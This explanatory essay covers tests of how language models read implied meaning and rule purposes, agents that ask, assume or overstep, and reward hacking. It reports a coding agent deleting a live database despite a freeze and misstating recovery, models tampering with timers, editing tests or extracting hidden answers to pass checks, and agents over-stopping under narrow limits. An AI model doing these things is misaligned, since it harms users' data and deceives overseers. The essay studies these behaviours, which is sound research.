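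Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had already shown in 2023 that a pass can be misleading. In a standard story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a woman who has never seen the bag reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly said she would expect chocolate. Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was transparent plastic and she could see the popcorn, but the model still said she would expect chocolate. He argued that researchers should start out sceptical and give such failures more weight than a high average score.

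That is a reasonable rule for finding out what a model has learned. A system that tracks what the woman can see would answer correctly for both bags, while one that has learned how such stories usually end would do so only for the opaque one. But a person who skims a familiar puzzle may also miss a changed word, so one failure isn't enough to judge what the system can do. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and its successors may have seen Ullman's versions in training, so the transparent bag is now most useful as a pattern for new tests.

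Another way to test the inference is with a game that requires players to use it. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which five players receive the same word and a sixth, the spy, receives a different one. No player, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each player describes their word in a sentence, and the group votes out whoever seems to have the different word. The spy wins by surviving until two players are left.

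Agents that simply played won 9.6 percent of their games as the spy. Agents told to infer everyone's role first, including their own, won about 13.8 percent, and those that also checked their reasoning with a logic program won 17.1 percent. Inferring the roles explicitly seems to have helped, but even the best agents were usually found out. If everyone voted at random, a spy among six players would survive four eliminations a third of the time. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, and there is no human score for comparison.

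### The text of a rule and its purpose

Tests of implied meaning usually have an answer that nearly everyone accepts. Rules are harder because people can agree on what a rule says and what it is for, but still disagree about whether someone broke it.

In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, he said, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. He argued that every general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, in which a judge has to consider more than the word's meaning. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied the same year that even the core depends on purpose. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is undoubtedly a vehicle,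 but nobody can tell whether the rule forbids it without asking what the rule is for.

Fuller's truck is a case where a rule's text and its purpose come apart. Experimental researchers including Guilherme Almeida, Ivar Hannikainen and Noel Struchiner have studied how ordinary people handle such cases, and found that they rely on both. A rule against shoes in an apartment, which exists to keep the floor clean, gives four kinds of case:

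| | The text is broken | The text is not broken |
|---|---|---|
| **The purpose is defeated** | Someone walks in with dirty boots | Someone walks in with very dirty bare feet |
| **The purpose is not defeated** | Someone walks in with brand new shoes | Someone walks in with clean bare feet |

In 2024 Almeida and colleagues reported that language models' judgments in several such experiments correlated very highly with people's. But the stories were on the open web, so the models might have been repeating their training data. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025; extended August 2026) tested four models on new stories that matched the old ones but were written after the models had been trained. In one old story, a man brings a naughty pet monkey into a restaurant that bans dogs because unruly pets disturb customers. In the new version, a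 woman brings a squawking parrot.

The 115 human participants and the models rated on a seven-point scale whether the person had broken the rule. The rule's text and its purpose both affected every model's ratings, on old and new stories alike. The researchers had expected people to treat the two sets the same way, but breaking the text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old stories and 2.78 in the new ones. The models' ratings shifted in the same direction. They could not have copied this difference from published results, because nobody had published it, so this is good evidence against simple memorisation. It is weaker evidence of a general grasp of rules, since the new stories had the same structure as the old ones.

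A second experiment used four newer, smaller models and varied the instructions and the direction of the scale. The median correlation with people's ratings was about 0.91. Another experiment varied how much GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and three other recent models could reason before answering. Most gave much the same judgments either way, though Claude Sonnet 5 put somewhat less weight on the text when it reasoned for longer.

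Individual models can still strongly favor the text or the purpose. In an experiment with yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus said the rule had been broken in at least 89 percent of cases where someone had violated only its text, and in at most 24 percent of cases where someone had defeated only its purpose. So it would usually have said that wearing brand new shoes broke the rule and that walking in with dirty feet did not. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were much more evenly divided.

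That experiment also used time limits to test for memorisation. People give more weight to purpose when they have to answer within four seconds, and more weight to text when they have to wait fifteen seconds. Nunes and colleagues told the models about these limits without changing how much computation they could do, so the limits should not have affected their answers. They had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded partly as people do, and two of the newer, smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, followed the human pattern. In those two, some of the resemblance to people may well be imitation.

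The stories state what the rule is for, which is a more serious limitation for instructions than for law. The results show that a purpose can affect a model's judgment once the model has read it, but not that the model would have worked out the purpose itself. A "No dogs" notice on a restaurant door, for example, leaves readers to infer its purpose.

The evidence is thinner when the rule appears without an explanation. *Speaking of Language* (2026) discusses whether the ban on vehicles covers skateboards, and reports that leading models' judgments about the ordinary meaning of legal words correlate to some extent with people's. But the models sometimes give an implausible answer when they must answer yes or no. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models apply 56 rules of conduct for AI systems. Most models tended to read the rules broadly,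 but the models disagreed with each other about many of the rules. Reading a rule broadly is also different from following its purpose, which sometimes calls for a narrower reading, as when someone brings a guide dog into the restaurant.

### The room and the octopus

Even if a future model passed all these tests, some philosophers and linguists would deny that it understood anything, and their reasons differ.

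The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with rules, written in English, for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer has nothing he lacks in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

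The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, with its rules and records, understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and do everything in his head, and still not know what the symbols meant. Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answered that the cameras would only supply more symbols.

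Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the link between the form of language and something outside it, what a speaker intends to communicate, and argued that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn this link. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies without seeing what the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander reports being attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it does not know what bears and sticks are.

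Searle's argument applies to any computer program, however it learned, while Bender and Koller's applies only to systems that learn from text alone. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) observe in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that the leading models no longer learn this way. The human judgments used in their later training carry some information about whether communication succeeded, and many models also learn from images.

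Cheng and Cotterell turned the octopus's predicament into a theorem. Let M be the speaker's intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. H stands for uncertainty, and I for how much one thing reveals about another:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the listener also knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. A larger total lowers the best accuracy that any system working from the words alone can reach, even with unlimited training.

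Suppose that half of the conversations about the window take place in the living room and half in the clinic, with the same numbers as before. A listener who hears "Can you open the window?" and knows the room will interpret it correctly 90 percent of the time. A listener who doesn't know the room does best by always assuming a question about ability, and will be right only 67 percent of the time, however much that listener has read.

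Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on Mandarin, whose speakers often leave out pronouns and ask, in effect, "Have chewing gum?" They tried to recover the intended pronoun from six models' internal representations of about 900,000 television subtitles, a fifth of which had no pronoun. Copying the pronoun when there was one and guessing "I" when there wasn't gave 85 percent accuracy, and the models did little better. The models were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

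The theorem supports less than Bender and Koller claimed. It limits any listener who lacks the context, including a person with only the subtitles. A user who writes "I'm too warm, can you open the window?" has stated the context. So the theorem is a good reason to give an assistant more information about the situation, but it doesn't show that a model fails to understand the information it gets.

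### The functional reply

Others think that understanding a word means being able to use it correctly. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a system could learn from text. Someone who has never touched a permit still knows a good deal about permits if they know that people apply for them, that officials can refuse them and that they allow an activity.

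On this view, researchers need a way to tell real competence from a lucky score. Nunes and colleagues propose several signs of competence: the system handles new cases, responds to changes that matter, ignores changes that don't, and remains stable when researchers alter how it runs. They add that resembling people is neither necessary nor sufficient for competence, so they give GPT-4o credit for ignoring the time limits that affect people.

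Searle could accept any test score, past or future, because he stipulated that the room's answers would be perfect. To refute him, someone would have to show that the argument itself fails, for instance that the whole system does understand Chinese. Because his argument is compatible with any score, it doesn't predict which requests a machine will get wrong, so it can't help someone decide whether to trust an assistant with a booking.

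Bender and Koller's claim is more open to disproof. They can accept high scores on familiar material, since their octopus also manages small talk, and they can attribute success with bears and sticks to the enormous amount people have written about both. A model trained only on text would count against their claim if it handled truly unfamiliar situations about as well as people do. The commercial models can't provide this test because they have also had other kinds of training. Their failures don't confirm the argument either, since they may have other causes.

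On the functional view, a high score is evidence of understanding only if the model still does well when the test is changed in relevant ways. The rule experiments are encouraging because the models responded to both text and purpose in new stories, under different instructions and on reversed scales. GPT-3.5's answer about the transparent bag counts against that model, as does any case where it keeps its answer despite a fact that should reverse it. If the best models kept failing in this way no matter how much they improved on ordinary tests, it would be hard to maintain that they understand.

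The functional view is less clear about how many failures are too many. More than a quarter of the people in the car wash poll chose to walk, and presumably all of them know what a car wash is. Ullman would let a revealing failure outweigh a good average, but many people would also fail by that standard. If only the average matters, a model can pass by learning how such stories usually end. One compromise is to ask whether the errors look like momentary lapses. A person who misses the transparent bag will usually correct the answer when someone points out the plastic, and will answer the next question of that kind correctly.

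## Incomplete tasks: when models ask, assume or go too far

Tests of implied meaning usually make a model choose an answer from the information it has. Someone who gets an unclear request at work can also ask what the other person meant, make a sensible assumption and mention it, guess without saying so, or decide that they know what the other person really needs and do more than they were asked to. Language models do all of these things, and the companies that build them have written down which they want and when.

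### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its section on the letter and spirit of instructions (27 October 2025 version) tells models to consider "not just the literal wording of instructions, but also the underlying intent". If the intent is unclear, a model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate.

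OpenAI wants models to avoid trivial questions, though, and to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. If someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI prefers an answer that doesn't spoil a child's belief, because a parent and child may be listening together. Asking whether a child is present would itself suggest that the tooth fairy isn't real.

The rules are stricter when a model acts. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. For longer tasks, it wants the model and the user to agree on which smaller goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and check. Before booking a business trip to London, for instance, the model might list its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and wait for approval. It must then stay within those limits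 even if exceeding them seems best for the user, though it can ask for wider ones. A model may also advise a user on a difficult situation with a peer, but it must not message the peer on its own initiative.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new version has five underlying values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the spec in which a model helps a user compare job offers. The model may consider that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it shows the user this assumption and lets them correct it.

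Infobae also reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle. In the 2025 version it was a root-level rule, which nobody could override, while users and developers could explicitly override user-level ones. If the levels still work that way, a user can now tell an agent to be less strict about controlling side effects. That is reasonable when the user is working on a disposable copy of their data, but less so when they are just tired of the warnings.

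*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. This seems to apply to the job-offer example, since few people would object to an assumption they can see and correct. A harder case would be a user who once said they wanted predictable hours but now seems excited about a job without them.

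Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026, which the company uses in training and treats as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, the document suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It says that stopping for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

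The two companies therefore agree on the main point, that a model can interpret a request generously when it answers but should be more careful when it acts. Their models may not always behave this way. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

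People often give an instruction bit by bit, as they remember things or see a first attempt. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues tested how models handle this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and maths problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user began with the overall aim and then revealed at most one more piece per message.

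One of the maths problems is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because eight melt each hour, so he gains only 12. If the melting is mentioned last, a model may already have answered "three hours", and it then has to discard that answer instead of adjusting it.

When the 15 models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, they scored 39 percent lower on average than when they received it complete. Their scores stayed close to the original ones when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, so rewording the instructions was not the main problem. The models tended to make assumptions early, attempt a full answer too soon, and then rely too heavily on that attempt. They could usually still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Their best runs were only somewhat worse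 than with the complete instruction, while the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled.

The users in that experiment never changed their minds, but those in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) do. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might reveal late in the conversation that they are vegan, revise the location to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking it. Every conversation ended with the user wanting exactly what an existing test question asks for, so the researchers could grade the final answer with that test's own answer key or checking program, without a language model as judge.

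They tested nine models on 200 maths problems, 100 database queries, 100 search questions and 50 coding tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-5.5 got right. Each kind of change happened twice per conversation, so the last row involves six changes.

| What changed during the conversation | Maths | Database | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (complete request in one message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
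| The user revealed details | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| The user revised details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| The user switched tasks | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revealing details gradually barely affected GPT-5.5's maths and database scores. This suggests newer models handle split instructions better than those of 2025, although the later study revealed details in only two steps. Switching tasks lowered scores more in both subjects, perhaps because the model had to ignore some of the conversation while using the rest. Tack and colleagues say that performance generally gets worse as more kinds of change are combined. That holds for maths, but in search GPT-5.5 did worst when the user only revealed details, and better when the user also revised them and switched tasks. The paper doesn't explain why.

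The coding results need the most caution. When the user's wishes changed, GPT-5.1 fell from 72 percent to zero, Grok 4.20 from 84 percent to zero, and Mistral Large 3 from 56 percent to zero. Each agent could use its tools only a limited number of times per message, usually 100, and the researchers say that several agents, including GPT-5.1, reached this limit, mostly by looking through files. DeepSeek V3.2 showed no drop, but the researchers had given it 200 uses because it tended to hit the limit. A score of zero may therefore reflect how an agent used its limited tool calls more than whether it understood the user.

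Another experiment helps separate failing to infer what the user wants from failing to act on it. GPT-5.5 answered 80 percent of the database questions correctly when it got the whole request at once, but only 65 percent with two task switches. When the researchers kept the switches but restated everything the user currently wanted in each message, it answered 75 percent correctly. So about ten of the 15 lost points came from losing track of what the user wanted. The model lost the other five even when given the correct request, presumably because the earlier conversation distracted it. This division is rough because the test had only 100 questions, but it suggests that users can improve results by restating the whole request after changing it.

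The user in these conversations mostly followed a script, so asking a question would not have gotten a model the missing detail any sooner. The study therefore measures how well models handle details as the user supplies them, not whether they ask when they should.

### Goals the user never mentions

Some users never mention a goal because they misunderstand how things work or assume the system already knows what they want. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a bank's chatbot to pay their rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from their current account, which empties it and triggers overdraft fees. It followed the instruction but failed to meet the user's unstated goal of avoiding those fees.

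The researchers call a stated goal misaligned with a person's true goals if some sequence of actions would achieve everything the person stated but still miss something they wanted. For example, "wake me at six" is misaligned if the person has a 6:30 flight, because an assistant could wake them at six and they would still miss it.

Sikes and Sreedharan used 500 planning puzzles from five families to test whether models can find the missing goals. In Blocksworld, for example, a robot stacks blocks, and in Driverlog, drivers deliver packages by truck. Each puzzle had two to six true goals, and the researchers left at least one off the list they showed the model. They also gave the imaginary person false beliefs about the starting situation, such as where a block was. The model saw the real situation, the situation as the person imagined it, and the person's plan, which would work only if those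 beliefs were true. It then had to name every true goal and nothing else.

The plan gives useful clues about goals the person didn't state. If it includes calibrating a camera, and none of the stated goals requires that, the person probably wants a photograph. But some steps may be there only because of a mistaken belief, so a model can't assume the person wants everything in the plan.

In a second round, each model first wrote questions about the person's goals. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, played the person and answered the questions. The table shows how often two models then gave a completely correct list. The main prompt was the same in both rounds.

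| Puzzle family | Gemma-4-26B without questions (percent) | With questions | Qwen3.5-27B without questions (percent) | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Childsnack | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Driverlog | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Satellite | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Asking questions more than tripled Gemma's score on Blocksworld but made little difference elsewhere, and Qwen did worse in four of the five families. After asking, Gemma found more of the hidden goals in every family, but both models also more often added goals the person didn't have, and an agent that acted on those lists would do things nobody had asked for. The share of lists with added goals rose from 17 to 33 percent for Gemma and from 11 to 36 percent for Qwen.

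The results were partly due to flawed answers from the model playing the person. It sometimes listed every goal outright, which made the puzzle too easy, and sometimes falsely claimed that there were no goals beyond those already stated. A real person might be clearer or vaguer, and the study cannot show which. Gemma and Qwen are also small compared with the leading commercial models.

Sikes and Sreedharan also report that no model asked a question unless told to. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the first-round prompt instructed the models to name the goals in a single reply.

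### Whether agents ask before they search, code or delete

A fairer test has to let the agent ask for missing information. To test search agents this way, Mingyi Deng and colleagues built InteractComp, a set of 210 questions that leave out details the agent needs to tell the right answer from a similar, wrong one. The agent could search the web or ask a simulated user for more information. The best of 17 models answered only 13.7 percent correctly, compared with 71.5 percent when the missing details were in the question. Forcing the models to ask more questions raised their scores considerably. Evidently, they could use the user's answers but were too confident to ask for them.

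Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran a similar test on coding agents in 2025, using descriptions of real software problems with much of the detail removed. Agents that could question a simulated user who had the full description did up to 74 percent better than agents that could not. But the models were poor at recognising which descriptions were incomplete, a serious weakness in practice, where nobody tells the agent that something is missing.

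Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included some of the newest models of October 2026 and looked at actions that cannot be undone. In one task, a user tells an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The request implies that there is only one. The researchers varied whether that was true and how much the agent's search revealed about it.

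They used 16 tasks of this kind and ran each agent 80 times under each condition. The table shows how often agents went ahead with the action. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| Matching records | What the search shows | 36 earlier agents (percent; 35 for the note) | Three newest models (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80 | 96 to 100 |
| Two | The first record only | 79 | 93 to 100 |
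| Two | The first record and a note that others may match | 79 | 3 to 14 |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Two | Both records | 20 | 0 |

When the search results showed one reservation but gave the total as two, the earlier agents still cancelled the visible one more than half the time. Most of them could report the total correctly when the researchers asked about it separately, so they had the information but didn't use it, like the models that mentioned a problem with an errand and carried on anyway. Showing the agents the second record made much more difference than letting them know it existed.

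When there were two records, the newest models looked up the second one every time and never cancelled anything. They almost always acted when there was only one record, so they weren't avoiding action in general. Their selectivity, in the sense used for the matched pairs of errands, was close to 1 on these tasks. The researchers scored only whether an agent acted, so the result doesn't show whether the agents that didn't act asked a good question instead.

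More reasoning can produce the same habit in an older model. GPT-OSS-120B looked up the second record less than 10 percent of the time at low effort and more than 90 percent at high effort. At high effort, it acted in fewer than 5 percent of the cases with two records, but almost every time there was only one.

The second row of the table shows a problem that a smarter model would not solve. If a search returns only the first match and gives no sign of another, the agent cannot tell whether there are two Sophia Silvas or one. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent in this position must act equally often in both cases, at least until it asks the user. It could ask every time, but that would annoy customers who have only one reservation, whereas a better search tool would solve the problem for everyone.

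The researchers demonstrated this on tau-bench, a standard test in which agents serve simulated customers. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode to the test's online shop. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also required the customer's street, the agents succeeded about as often as they had with one customer, provided the customer knew the street and told the truth.

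The user's wording can also help. In other tasks, the user wanted a folder deleted, but the search showed that it contained one item. Among the 27 agents that reliably deleted empty folders, or did the equivalent in similar tasks, the average rate of going ahead was 67 percent when the user said nothing about the contents and 28 percent when the user added "It is empty." The agents apparently treated the remark as something to check. But adding "There is only one" to the other kind of request raised the rate from 65 to 78 percent among the 18 agents that acted reliably when only one record matched. Users who want to protect themselves are therefore better off describing the record the agent will act on than ruling out others.

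### When a question is worth asking

Asking also has a downside, so whether a model should ask depends on how likely its best guess is to be wrong and how much damage a wrong guess would do. Suppose a shop owner tells a coding agent, "Write a script that removes duplicate customers from our database, and run it." The owner hasn't said what counts as a duplicate. It could mean two records with the same email address, or two that are identical in every field. If a married couple share an email address, the first reading would delete one spouse's record.

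The figures in this example are invented, and all times are the owner's. There is an 80 percent chance that the owner means records with the same email address. If the agent deletes by email address and the owner meant identical records, restoring the missing customers takes three hours. If it deletes only identical records and the owner meant those with the same email address, some duplicates remain, and it takes ten minutes to notice them and run the script again. Answering a question takes five minutes, mostly because of the interruption.

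| What the agent does | If the owner means same email (80%) | If the owner means identical records (20%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes by email | 0 | 180 | 36 |
| Deletes only identical records | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Asks first | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Makes a backup, then deletes by email | 0 | 10 | 2 |

If the agent can't make a backup, it should ask, because asking takes five minutes, which is less than the average time lost by acting on either guess. The more probable reading is the worse guess because so much time is lost if it's wrong. If the owner is asleep and waiting for an answer would waste more than eight minutes, the agent should delete only the identical records and leave the rest for the morning.

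With a backup, asking is no longer worthwhile. The agent can go with the more probable reading and tell the owner what it assumed. In general, when the agent has one reasonable guess, it should ask if

(chance that the guess is wrong) × (cost of a wrong guess) > cost of the question

For deleting by email, the threshold is 5 / 0.2, or 25 minutes. If a wrong guess wastes more time than that, asking takes less time on average than guessing.

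An agent may be able to avoid both the question and the risk by checking the data. If customer records with the same email address also match in every other field, both readings delete the same records and the agent doesn't need to ask. Zhao and colleagues propose a similar standard, under which an agent should look up the answer if it can and otherwise ask the user. It may also act first and tell the user about its doubt afterwards, as long as the user can still undo the action.

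One weak point of the calculation is that it uses the agent's own estimate of how likely its guess is to be right. If the agent were 99 percent sure that the owner meant email addresses, it would put the average loss from deleting by email at 1.8 minutes and would not ask, even if there were no backup. Overconfidence of the kind InteractComp found therefore keeps the agent from asking the questions that matter.

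A backup also helps only if the owner finds out that something may have gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a version of their tasks in which the action could be undone. Agents that had held back before now acted more often. Twelve of the agents acted after seeing a count of two records, but 11 of those 12 told the user about the doubt in no more than half of those cases.

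### Going beyond the request

An agent can also infer the purpose of a request, correctly or not, and use it to justify actions the user never authorised. An agent asked to fix one failing test might infer that the user wants working software, then upgrade a library, rewrite a configuration file and delete old data that seems to be in the way. Each step might serve that purpose, but the user asked for one repair and now has to find out what else has changed.

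The best-known case of an agent destroying a user's data came in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor building an app with Replit's coding agent, reported that the agent had deleted his live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

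The agent wrote afterwards that it had seen empty query results and panicked. Language models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, so this is weak evidence of what happened. The agent may have treated getting the app to work as more important than the freeze, or it may have run a routine command without taking the freeze into account. Either way, Lemkin had stated the limit outright, so the failure did not come from misjudging an unstated wish.

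He wanted literal obedience, as people often do when their instructions set limits. A freeze is meant to hold even when someone thinks they have a good reason to make a change. The user gains very little from declaring one if the agent overrides it whenever its own reasoning favors a change. When a limit appears to be a mistake, the agent can still flag this and wait.

Users may also have reasons that the agent cannot see. A lawyer might ask an agent to replace a company's name throughout a contract and change nothing else. If the agent also tidies up a clumsy sentence to improve the contract, it may change wording that both sides spent a week negotiating. Even if they didn't, the lawyer now has to read the whole document again, when checking a change of name would have taken a minute.

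This is a good argument for OpenAI's rule that a model must keep to what it has agreed with the user, even when it thinks something else would be better for them. The user loses some help they would have welcomed, but can predict what the agent will do. The agent can still mention the clumsy sentence, so the lawyer gets most of the benefit of its judgment without the risk.

However, a written limit on its own can make agents too cautious. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the agents' instructions that restricted them to what the user's words authorised. When the search showed one record and a count of two, this reduced the share of cases in which earlier agents acted from 54 to 9 percent. But it also made most agents act less often, by more than 20 percentage points, when there was only one record and no reason to stop. An agent that keeps stopping in such cases creates another risk, because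 people get used to approving whatever it asks and may approve a serious request, such as deleting a database, without reading it. OpenAI warns about this habit in the 2025 Spec and advises against limits so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions.

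## Systems that can state the purpose and act against it

An agent that rewrites a clumsy sentence in a contract has exceeded the lawyer's instructions, but the new sentence may well be better. In reward hacking, an agent passes the test for success without doing the real work. Reward hacking was a problem in machine learning well before machines could follow written instructions.

### The boat that went in circles

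In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained this way to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used those points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

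The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Without finishing the race, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

Designers often add rewards along the way because an untrained agent rarely reaches the final goal by chance. Google DeepMind (2020) points out that such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are based on a *potential*, a number assigned to each situation. In the simplest version, each move earns

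reward = potential after the move − potential before the move

If the potential is the distance covered along the course, a boat that advances ten metres gains ten points and loses them again when it goes back. A full circle therefore earns no points, whereas the targets in the lagoon gave points on every lap.

*EvilGenie* (2025) describes an early case. GenProg, a system that evolved computer code by trial and selection, had to sort a list and returned an empty one. This passed because the checking program only tested whether the output was in order, and an empty list counts as ordered.

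Neither system had any representation of what its designers wanted. The boat agent had learned which actions raised the score, but not what a race is or why anyone would want to finish one. Because it had no way to infer its designers' purpose, it could not knowingly act against it.

### Changing the clock

Language models can often infer the purpose behind an instruction. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, reported that several leading models were reward hacking on its tests even though they could describe what their designers wanted.

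OpenAI had already summarised some of METR's findings in the safety report for its model o3 that April. In one task, o3 had to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster, and a scoring program timed the result. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring. One method was to replace the calls to the timing functions so that the program recorded a tiny running time however long the operation took.

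Across all of METR's tasks, o3 attempted something of this kind roughly 1 percent of the time. *EvilGenie* cites METR's later figure for GPT-5 of 18 in 789 attempts, or 2.3 percent. The rate varied widely between tasks. In one, the agent had to speed up a program that trained a model, while keeping the trained model close to a reference copy. The agent could skip the training and submit the copy, and METR found that o3 cheated in nearly every run.

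METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, and o3 answered no every time. So o3 could recognise the mismatch, at least when asked about it.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

METR's tasks usually had an honest solution, but Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* to have none. They took coding tasks with a written specification and automatic tests, then changed the tests to contradict the specification. In one task, a function has to count the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. The correct count for one range is 2, but the altered test requires 3.

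The agents had instructions to give the specification priority over the tests, so an agent that passed the tests had, with rare exceptions, violated the specification. A few agents still passed when they couldn't see the tests, mostly because their code was general enough to handle unexpected tests.

The main set consists of 349 real software problems. In one version, the researchers kept each original test and added a contradictory one. GPT-5 passed 54 percent of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and o3 49 percent, and the average for all the models was 38 percent. In another version, the researchers changed a single expected value, and GPT-5 passed 76 percent. But it passed only 2.9 percent when they made the same change to a set of 103 shorter programming puzzles.

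These rates are not comparable with METR's 1 or 2.3 percent, because an honest agent must fail every task in ImpossibleBench. They measure how often a model cheats when it cannot pass the tests honestly, not how often it cheats in everyday programming.

The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models mostly edited the tests, although the instructions prohibited this in capital letters. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. For example, when two tests required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any text.

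Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the puzzles. With looser wording, GPT-5 cheated up to 92 percent of the time and o3 more than 85 percent. Zhong and colleagues then told the models to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, and not to shape their code to pass it. GPT-5's rate fell to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent.

The same kind of instruction helped much less on the real software problems. The table shows the percentage of tasks with contradictory tests that each model passed by cheating.

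| What the agent could do or had to do | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the specification and leave the tests alone | 66 | 55 | – |
| Also stop and explain if a test is flawed | 54 | 50 | 49 |
| Also end the task by asking for human help | 9 | much smaller drop | 12 |

The last row suggests that the setup caused part of the problem. Before the researchers added the option to end the task, the instructions said to stop at a flawed test, but agents had to complete a fixed number of turns and got a failure message after each unsuccessful submission. An agent that correctly stopped and explained why would have been told again to pass the test. OpenAI's models cheated far less once they could end the task.

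### The problem in 2026

By June 2026, cheating was common enough to make one of the best-known measures of AI progress hard to interpret. METR (2026) estimates a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these cheating attempts.

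| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
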